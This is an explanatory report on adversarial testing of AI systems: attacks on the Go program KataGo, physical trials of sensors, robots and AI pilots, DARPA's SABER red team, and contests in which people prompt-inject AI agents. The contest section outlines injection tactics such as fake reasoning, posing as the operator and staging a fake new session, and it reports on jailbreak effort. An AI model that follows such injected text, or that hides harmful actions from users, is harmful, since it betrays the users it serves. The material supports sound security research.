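| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Another cyclic attacker | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Another cyclic attacker | 56% |
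| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Attacker from the last round | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Attacker from the last round | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Attacker trained separately | 81% |
| Program with a new type of network | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 78% |

Wu produced the December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo by continuing to train it on cyclic positions, adding new ones as players found them. The December version never lost to the original attacker, but two newly trained attackers beat it. One used another variant of the cyclic attack. The other, called the "gift" attacker, exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Wu added positions from both attacks to the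 training in February 2024. The researchers then trained a third attacker, which built larger rings and beat the May version in most games.

Tseng and colleagues built their own first defence over nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo, with 18 per cent of its games played against the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against in nearly every game, but at 4,096 visits it lost most games to the attacker trained in the last round. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defence's computing and without meeting any of the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made some attacks much harder. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original KataGo won 66 per cent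 of games against the defended version when both searched equally far.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. A defender can therefore learn to resist a known attack with fairly little computation, but finding the next attack takes much more.

The last defence used a different type of network. Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that this might be why they misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program around a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained cyclic attacker. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. The new program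 had much less training than KataGo, and less than the attacker, so a larger version might do better. Still, the result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone caused the weakness. The researchers now mainly suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a better result for a network that mixes the two designs, which cut the cyclic attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But the paper left other attack strategies to future work, and in every case above a newly trained attacker broke the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found that other kinds of trained agent also need to be tested against new attackers. It tested six defences against 432 attackers each, and the attackers that did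 best against one defence were mostly different from those that did best against another. A tester who reuses an old attacker on a new defence will therefore probably overrate the defence.

Wang and colleagues had hoped that training a program against a varied population of opponents, often called a league, might make it harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter, where a newly trained opponent beat the league-trained program about 94 per cent of the time. Results from smaller games are more encouraging. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), opponents trained to exploit a program for a three-player version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, won less and less as the program gained experience from self-play. *GPT-Red* (2026) extends the method beyond games by training attacking and defending language models against each other.

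### A crowd and a directed search

Thousands of people played OpenAI Five over three days and won 42 games, while a small research team trained an attacker that beat KataGo almost every time. The programs and games were different, so the KataGo result does not prove that Five had a similar hidden flaw. KataGo's own history is a closer comparison. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their attacker did. This comparison is still a little unfair, because most of those people were using KataGo to practice or analyze games, not to look for weaknesses.

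The directed search had practical advantages over the Arena's crowd. It could play for as long as the researchers would pay for computing, and it could start by playing weak versions of its target, whereas the crowd played only the finished Five. It also had no habits of good play to unlearn. A strong Go player has spent years learning to avoid positions like those in the cyclic attack, and would have no obvious reason to build one against the best program in the world. The Arena's winners were mostly top-ranked players, whose habits may have limited them in the same way.

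A crowd can still find common weaknesses. GameTheAI is a website where people play language models at Battleship, noughts and crosses and three other simple games. Visitors needed no special training to do well. The 31 model versions tested, including variants of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, won only about 5.5 per cent of 4,150 matches.

The Arena showed that thousands of people without a copy of the program could not find an easy trick in three days. That does not justify the added confidence Brockman said it gave OpenAI that future systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert". The result is useful to a company that keeps its system on its own servers and limits how often each customer can try. But keeping a system private is only a partial defence. People beat FineArt, a closed program, with a method that a machine had found by attacking KataGo, which anyone can download.

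### What games leave out

Every attack on KataGo used legal Go moves, but someone trying to get past a guard robot can also cut its power or bribe the person who hears the alarm. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when an adversary can interfere with the rules. Its adversary could remove some of a program's legal moves in small card games. In the largest game, well-chosen removals gave the adversary 4.8 times as much advantage as random ones, and the programs did not recover with further training.

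Games also have nearly perfect scoring. Apart from the abandoned games, nobody could dispute who had won in the Arena, and the Go researchers could count thousands of results automatically. The score also measures everything the program is meant to do. A guard robot that raised the alarm at every leaf would catch every intruder but be useless. A Go program cannot make itself safe by being useless in this way, so Tseng and colleagues expected the game to be an unusually favourable place to achieve robustness. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and neither study can establish how common such flaws are elsewhere.

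Losing a game also has almost no consequences. A beaten team in the Arena could queue for another game, and KataGo's attacker could lose every game in its early training without harming anyone. A burglar caught by the guard robot can't keep practicing this way. Testers also risk more with a robot. KataGo can start a new game after a loss, but a robot that falls on somebody may need repairs, and the person may need hospital treatment.

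## Physical trials against people told to beat the machine

In a physical trial, the adversary and anyone near the machine can get hurt. A person sneaking up on a camera risks almost nothing, but one dodging a running robot may break an ankle, and a pilot fighting a software-controlled jet could die in a collision. American researchers have run trials at each of these levels of risk and set tighter rules for the more dangerous ones.

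### Marines against a sensor

Squad X, a DARPA programme, developed sensors and autonomous machines to help infantry squads detect what was around them. One of its AI systems had to recognise people approaching through a city. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA turned the exercise into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot before the system detected him.

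Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached.

Root told this story to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who included it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. The evidence is therefore one participant's recollection. The article describes the methods of only five of the eight Marines, and leaves out how long they had, whether they could tell when the system detected someone, and how often the system raised false alarms.

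The main result would hold even if many details of the account were misremembered. If all eight attempts were independent, eight successes would put the Marines' true success rate above 69 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The two somersaulters shared a method, as did the two Marines in the box, but counting each pair as one attempt only lowers the bound to 61 per cent. The system had a large gap in what it could recognise, and the Marines found it quickly.

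The system failed because its training data showed people walking, and a somersaulting person looks different. Scharre calls this *distributional shift*, in which a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. If DARPA had sent more Marines to walk up to the sensor, the system would probably have done well, and the test would not have revealed that a box could fool it.

DARPA could let the Marines approach however they liked because the system only detected people and could not hurt them. But the lack of danger made the trial less realistic. Marines who expected gunfire would probably not somersault across 300 metres, and a sentry beside the sensor would have heard them giggling. The trial tested the software alone, so it is better evidence about an unattended camera in a warehouse than about a squad whose members are also watching and listening. Scharre warned that the result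 did not show what AI could do by 2023.

### A robot dog and a human opponent

In 2026, Wu and colleagues had a person play a touchdown game against a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The attacker had to reach a line before time ran out, and the defender had to prevent it. The robot played both roles, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or started a collision. The field for games between two robots measured 5.2 by 3.0 metres, and the researchers give no separate size for the game against a human.

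The person could run, feint and turn at will, but could not hide, because both players carried trackers. Two base stations at opposite corners of the field located the trackers, so the robot received its opponent's position without having to see the person.

The researchers compared five ways of training the robot in simulation. Four of them teach a single policy both to win and to stay safe. "Early termination" ends a practice game at the first safety violation, and "reward penalty" deducts points for each one. "Constrained policy optimisation" and "PPO-Lagrangian" both set a limit on violations but enforce it differently. In the fifth, the researchers' own method, one policy is trained to win, and a separate *safety filter* checks each move before the robot makes it.

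To build the filter, the researchers first ignored touchdowns and trained two policies against each other. One tried to keep the robot upright, inside the field and clear of its opponent, while the other tried to make it fail. They also trained a *critic*, a network that estimates how safe the robot will remain after a given action if its opponent then does its worst. Only afterwards did they train a policy to win the game, with the filter already switched on. During a match, the robot's computer repeats these steps 50 times a second:

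1. The winning policy proposes a movement for the twelve leg joints.
2. The critic rates the proposal, assuming the most harmful response from the opponent.
3. If the rating is good enough, the robot makes the movement unchanged.
4. If it is not, the filter searches for the most similar movement that the critic accepts.
5. If a fixed number of search steps finds none, the policy that learned only to stay safe takes over.

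Each robot then played ten rounds in each role against a human:

| Training method | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: safe rounds | Defending: held until time ran out | Defending: safe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | 70% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Early termination | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Reward penalty | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
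| PPO-Lagrangian | 20% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

The robot with the filter did best on every measure except defensive safety, where only the robot that never got in its opponent's way did better. Falls and boundary crossings counted as unsafe, as did collisions, so the filtered robot may not have hit anyone in its three unsafe rounds. Wu and colleagues do not say what made those rounds unsafe, though they do show a robot trained with constrained policy optimisation colliding with the person.

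Ten rounds leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval, by the exact binomial method, is 44 to 97 per cent for eight safe rounds out of ten, 55 to nearly 100 per cent for nine out of ten, and 35 to 93 per cent for the 70 per cent completion rates.

The comparison with early termination is especially weak. If both methods were safe in 70 per cent of attacking rounds, a gap of two or more rounds in ten would appear about 46 per cent of the time. The researchers would have needed around 80 rounds with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of telling true rates of 80 and 60 per cent apart. The gap to constrained policy optimisation, eight safe rounds to none, is far too large to be explained by chance.

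The simulated games are stronger evidence for the filter, at least against other software. Each method was tested in 31,200 simulated games of the attack-and-defence version. The filtered robot was safe in 88 per cent of its games, and the early-termination robot in 70 per cent.

Wu and colleagues mention "a human opponent" but do not say how many people played, whether they belonged to the research team, or whether they knew which method they were facing. If one person played all 100 rounds, they would have learned the robot's habits and grown tired, so the order of the methods could have affected the results. A researcher might also unintentionally go easier on the method they hoped would win.

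The person's measured speeds count somewhat against that suspicion. Their average peak speed was 2.14 metres per second against the filtered attacker and 1.30 against the attacker trained with constrained policy optimisation. Wu and colleagues conclude that their robot faced the hardest test, although 2.14 metres per second is only a jogging pace. The figures also show that the methods did not face the same opposition, because a person doesn't need to run after a robot that is about to fail by itself.

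Engineers can't get the same benefit by adding a filter after training. When the researchers added one to the early-termination robot in simulation, its safe rate in the attack-and-defence game stayed at about 69 per cent and its win rate fell from 68 to 46 per cent. A policy trained without the filter keeps selecting moves that the filter has to block.

Wu and colleagues also prove that if both sides have perfect filters, an opponent who sticks to safe moves cannot exploit a robot that plays optimally. But their own filter is an approximation, and a live adversary may not stick to safe moves. In the two-robot version, a collision counts against the robot that was moving faster toward the other. If the same rule applied against a human, a person willing to be hit could win by stopping in the robot's path. A saboteur might do this, though few participants would for a point in a game.

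Reckless opponents are easy to include in simulation, and the researchers tried some. In the two-robot game, the most damaging opponent's wins against the filtered robot exceeded its losses by 11 per cent of games, compared with 54 to 75 per cent against the other methods. In the physical game, the filter protected the person, as did a rule that a collision ended the round. Wu and colleagues mention no protective clothing or emergency stop.

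### An AI pilot against an F-16

In August 2020, DARPA held a simulated dogfighting contest as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme. An AI pilot from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. In earlier rounds against other AI pilots, it had flown straight at its opponents while firing, and had sometimes turned away within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity noted that training rules normally keep American pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid such head-on attacks.

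Defense News reported that the developers had not yet trained the AI to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The simulation also let it exceed the F-16's structural limits, and the developers added rules against this only shortly before live flights, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). Heron's program could risk a collision, or a turn that would break a real jet, without penalty, so the 5–0 score is weak evidence of how it would have done in the air.

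The programme used the X-62A for its live flights. This heavily modified two-seat F-16 belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School. In December 2022, AI pilots flew it against simulated opponents on 12 flights, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. Because the opponents were simulated, these flights put only the X-62A and its crew at risk.

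In September 2023, the X-62A began two weeks of flights against a human adversary in an F-16, sometimes from a starting position that put the AI at a disadvantage. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet (about 600 metres), twenty times the distance of the closest passes in the simulator. At the reported 1,200 miles per hour, a jet covers 2,000 feet in just over a second.

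Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disengage the AI. They never had to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The pilots were the main safeguard, and they and the F-16's crew were also the people most likely to die in a collision.

Nobody has disclosed who won. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, refused to give the result, saying it was classified. He said the purpose was to show that AI pilots could be tested safely in air combat.

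The flights support that claim only up to a point. The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if the human pilots never needed to intervene, the true rate of flights requiring intervention could still be as high as 13 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The system under test also kept changing, so the flights were not repeated trials of the same machine. The team retrained its AI pilots daily and reprogrammed them overnight, according to The Washington Times (2024), and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in all.

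The official accounts describe the starting positions and the order of the manoeuvres, but not what the F-16's pilots were free to try. A pilot determined to find the AI's worst behaviour might lure it towards the ground, or fly at it to see whether it gave way. Asking for either would be reckless with two colleagues in the other cockpit. The trial shows that an AI pilot can fight within agreed limits against a person who also keeps to them, but it cannot show how the AI would cope with an enemy who doesn't.

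### Air-combat trials in 2025 and 2026

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing held a similar trial in 2025. An AI pilot called Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic and, on 3 June, faced a crewed Gripen D. With a safety pilot aboard, Centaur manoeuvred beyond visual range and issued commands to fire, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. Fighting at long range makes a collision much less likely but leaves out the close turning fights in which the X-62A was tested.

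*Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (ASDNews, 2025) reports that the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and cut off the data that Centaur received from command. But the testers chose these variations, whereas a live adversary might have decided when to cut the data link.

In April 2026, the X-62A made 27 intercepts over eight flights against a T-38, a jet trainer. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, but this time an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked the real aircraft, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) explains. Lockheed Martin, which built the sensor and the AI pilot, calls the T-38 a "live target" in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), but does not say whether the T-38's pilot tried to get away or how many attempts the 27 intercepts took.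 The result shows that the AI can work from a real sensor, which it must do before it can face a real opponent, but it is not a test of robustness against one.

In a second experiment alongside the intercepts, the Air Force installed another company's AI pilot in the X-62A to evaluate updated constraints that should keep such software within limits set by the operator. The constraints have much the same purpose as the filter on the four-legged robot. If they work, testers might one day give the human adversary more freedom.

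By July 2026, AI was also flying F-16s converted from the ordinary fleet at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) said a pilot aboard could move between human and AI control at the flip of a switch. The agency plans to use these aircraft for fights beyond visual range involving several jets. Its announcement does not mention a human opponent in the flights so far.

For larger battles, the military is using simulation. In October 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported a plan for Marines and other service members to play wargames against an AI-controlled enemy, with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The players can lose a carrier without putting any sailors at risk, and the fleet shouldn't have to be restored for a real landing, as it was in Millennium Challenge.

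### How the US military plans such tests

The Department of Defense's current guidance, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends testing autonomous software on a series of stand-in machines, so that early mistakes do little damage. A developer might start with a simulation or a foam hobby aircraft, move to a small drone, then to the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft that will be used in combat.

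The department also recommends a hazard analysis before testing. Its example is an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory safety reviews, but before the first flight, a team of experts traced how each command from the software or its human operators could lead to an accident. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some issues concerned the handover between human and machine, which safety pilots rely on.

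For *adversarial testing*, the guidebook recommends "simulated adversary forces and AI" that repeatedly probe for weaknesses with different kinds of attack. The phrase could include people playing the enemy, but the details are mostly about software, and the suggested further reading is a paper on simulated tests of driverless cars. The department also recommends mixing live and simulated forces, as some ranges do. It admits that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match a real one, and warns that repeated attacks wear out the machine, so a programme may need spares.

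The department is clearer about giving testers a free hand once a system is in service, when it wants dedicated red teams to try to exploit the system or make it fail. It reasons that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare. That is a good reason to keep testing, but a weak reason to make red teams wait. An enemy who finds a rare failure can cause it on purpose, and soldiers may depend on the system once it is in service. The Marines beat the Squad X sensor in a day, long before anyone relied on it.

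DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is an attempt to build such a red team. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on military AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. SABER's team is supposed to attack working machines outdoors, in settings like those where soldiers would use them.

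The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, presented the plan in March 2025. The first target is a driverless ground vehicle crossing rough terrain, and the second is a drone with rotors. Each faces nine months of attacks, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. With four months of preparation and two of writing up, the programme lasts 24 months. The attackers can combine physical tricks such as camouflage and decoys with hacking, electronic warfare and manipulation of the AI model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

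Attackers must work by disrupting the AI, so an ordinary cyberattack that has no effect on it does not count. This rule keeps the experiments focused on what DARPA wants to study, but a real enemy would disable a vehicle by the easiest method available.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>*P* + θ<sub>T</sub>*T* + θ<sub>C</sub>*C*).

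*P* is the machine's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and money needed to produce the attack, each put on a common scale. The three θs are weights that add up to one. *R* rises when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less. DARPA wants *R* to be 20 per cent above the first experiment's level by the third experiment, and hopes for 40 per cent by the fourth.

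Suppose the vehicle averages 10 kilometres per hour undisturbed and 6 under attack, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is about 1.88. If the team then halves its preparation time, *T* falls to 0.25 and *R* rises to 2.22. That is an improvement of 19 per cent, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Assessing the vehicle's vulnerability therefore requires the three figures separately.

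When DARPA applies the formula to the drone, Bastian's slides give the "mission failure rate" as the measure under attack. Taken literally, this would make *P* larger and *R* smaller whenever the attackers did better. He presumably means the drone's success rate under attack, which would fit his general definition of *P*.

Both of SABER's targets are uncrewed, so its attackers can try to make the vehicle crash, which the F-16 pilots could not do. The organisers still have to keep people out of its way.

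In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in its field tests. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet.

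## Contests in which people attack language models and AI agents

An AI agent whose tools are simulated can't injure anyone or lose real money, so organisers can invite thousands of strangers to attack it. The security company Gray Swan AI has run two large contests of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect prompt injection.

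### From entry to verdict

On a website, participants choose a scenario and a model, write an attack, and immediately see how the agent responds. Each scenario has a *target behaviour*, the harmful thing the attacker must make the agent do. In one 2025 scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to obtain someone else's records. In a scenario from the later contest, an assistant checked a user's inbox for urgent messages. The participant wrote part of a marketing email in that inbox and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

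The 2025 challenge allowed both direct attacks, in which the participant talks to the agent, and indirect ones. In the 2026 competition, participants controlled one fixed piece of text, and the agent had one turn to respond. Participants could read the whole conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

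Some participants imitated the agent's operator and issued replacement rules. Others inserted fake reasoning, written as if the model had already approved the request, or made it appear that a new session had begun under different conditions. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 classes. Fake reasoning succeeded most often, but in only 4.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.2 per cent overall.

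The 2025 prize pool of $171,800 rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model, with several leaderboards to encourage different strategies and levels of skill. This range of prizes gives participants some reason to do more than repeat the easiest attack. The later contest had a pool of $40,000.

In 2025, AI systems judged each entry first, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government institutes for AI safety. In most scenarios of the 2026 competition, an attack had to pass two automatic checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the message hid the attack from the user. The organisers took the pass mark of 7 from earlier contests and did not test it on the new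 data.

This second check makes the reported rates much lower. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the second check, so its reported rate is 8.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts, and its reported rate is 0.5 per cent. The reported rates are the right ones to use if a user who learns of the attack can undo the action. The higher figures matter more for a payment that nobody can reverse.

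Finally, the organisers removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario by comparing the attacks' digital fingerprints. This removed only exact copies, because changing a single comma changes the fingerprint. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, spread across 21 scenarios and nine models, that presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel.

### What the participants achieved

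| | 2025 challenge | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

Zou and colleagues give a success rate of 12.7 per cent, nearly four times the figure in the table, because they divide by sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. The apparent improvement from 12.7 per cent to the later 3.2 per cent comes mostly from this change of unit. The two rates per attempt are nearly equal, but this doesn't show that agents failed to improve, because the second contest used newer models and different tasks, and required most attacks to stay hidden.

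In 2025, contest participants made every model perform every target behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2 per cent.

Zou and colleagues found Claude models the most robust of the 22. They then reran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios after ten. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of attacks that worked on some model, which a beginner would have to find or buy.

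In the 2026 competition, 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The rate was 1.0 and 1.3 per cent for two smaller Claude models, 4.8 per cent for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which faced about 19,600 attempts. By this measure, Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37, which is less than three times as many. The rate per attempt is more relevant when an attacker has only one try, while the number of scenarios matters more when an attacker has thousands.

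More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score about 85 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against one as against the other. Across all 13 models, the correlation between scores on that test and the attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a buyer can't rely on general ability instead of testing.

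Attacks also differed in strength. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. A tester who borrows attacks from a contest against weak models will therefore overestimate how well a strong model resists attack, much as a tester of Go programs would by reusing an old attacker.

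Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition and advised on its design, and its models performed best. OpenAI and Meta, whose models were also tested, had staff among the paper's authors too. Hidden model names and automatic judging make favouritism difficult, but they don't remove the influence of whoever chose the scenarios and settings.

### Easy targets and missing reasoning

When organisers pay for successful attacks, participants have a reason to look for the weakest model. Gray Swan therefore gave every participant a different set of random names for the models. The website listed the models alphabetically by these names and selected the first by default, so the default was random too. Participants couldn't choose a target by reputation, and two who compared results couldn't tell whether they had attacked the same model. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and the success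 rate of attacks on a model had no clear relation to how many people attacked it.

The design lets participants who discover a weak model stay with it, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro received some 60 per cent more attempts than Opus. A bigger concern is that each model faced only about a third of the participants, who had selected themselves. If the best attackers sought out the hardest models, those models would look weaker than they are. The organisers could have removed this doubt by assigning models at random, but participants would then have had less freedom.

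Many language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. The organisers ran ten of the thirteen models without this mode, so that models lacking it would not be at a disadvantage, but left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking therefore compares models tested with reasoning to models tested without it, and a rate measured without reasoning may be wrong for a customer who uses it.

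The error is probably modest. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30 per cent worked on the version with reasoning and 35 per cent on the version without. That comparison may understate the benefit of reasoning, because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten the version with reasoning. In the 2025 challenge, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. Gemini had reasoning, so a lack of it can't explain why Gemini came last.

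The organisers also asked developers to switch off any separate filters they had put around their models. The results therefore apply to the models alone, and a finished product with its filters on should be harder to attack.

### Later models

The models in both contests are now old. Dziemian and colleagues intended to hold new rounds every quarter for this reason. In their reruns, 16 per cent of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement comes from how they chose the attacks, because the collection included attacks that had beaten the older Gemini but none that participants had developed against the newer one.

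OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injection attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. But the attackers were software, and OpenAI had trained Astra against attackers of the same family. KataGo also did well against the attackers it had trained against, but not against a new one trained later. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. For jailbreaks, OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts by reporting how often a model resists all of a given number of attempts.

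### Counting expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long an expert needs to find a *universal jailbreak*, a jailbreak that works on a wide range of harmful requests.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both had safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times the effort. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so counting the systems broken would not show this improvement.

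The improvement did not extend to all systems or all kinds of request. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, said that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, took about a fifteenth as much effort to jailbreak as closed ones. UK AISI attributes most such differences to how much work developers put into their defences.

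Later reports concern hacking instead of biology. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint from The New York Times, said that the team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This may be the result described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which says a universal jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. The security vendor Penligent says OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6 reports new universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The drop from seven hours for biology to six for hacking doesn't show that safeguards got weaker, because the requests and systems were different.

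The 40-fold difference in measured hours comes from only two evaluations, so luck may explain part of it. The experts may also have had help that a criminal wouldn't. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. It also switched off some defences so that the team could attack the others separately. An outsider without this access would probably need longer.

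Measuring attacks in expert hours also leaves out computer time. The Star reports that in another attack, the team used its own software to send thousands of prompts to a model until the model complied. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, experts could need fewer hours to break a system even though its defences are no weaker.

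### How instructions steer the attackers

Contest participants choose how to attack, but the organisers choose the goal. In the 2026 competition, the organisers also fixed the exact action the attack had to produce and where the hostile text would appear. An attacker working under those rules can discover many ways to make an assistant hide an email, but won't learn whether it also sends confidential files to the wrong person unless a scenario includes that action.

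In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a task matters. They first reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. Some instructions were a single sentence, while others ran to hundreds of words with definitions, rules and example attacks. Even two exercises looking for the same harm in the same system could have instructions with almost nothing in common.

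The researchers then took five real sets of instructions written for people. One, credited to UK AISI, appears to come from the 2025 challenge. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm and at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model followed each version to write 100 attacks, and an automatic procedure refined them against five target models. This made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results:

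| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Broad category of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower category | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |

Some models showed larger effects than the averages. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent when they named a specific severe harm, such as making a poison. The researchers suggest that naming the harm triggered the model's refusals. A report based only on the specific instructions would have made GLM-5.2 look more than twice as safe.

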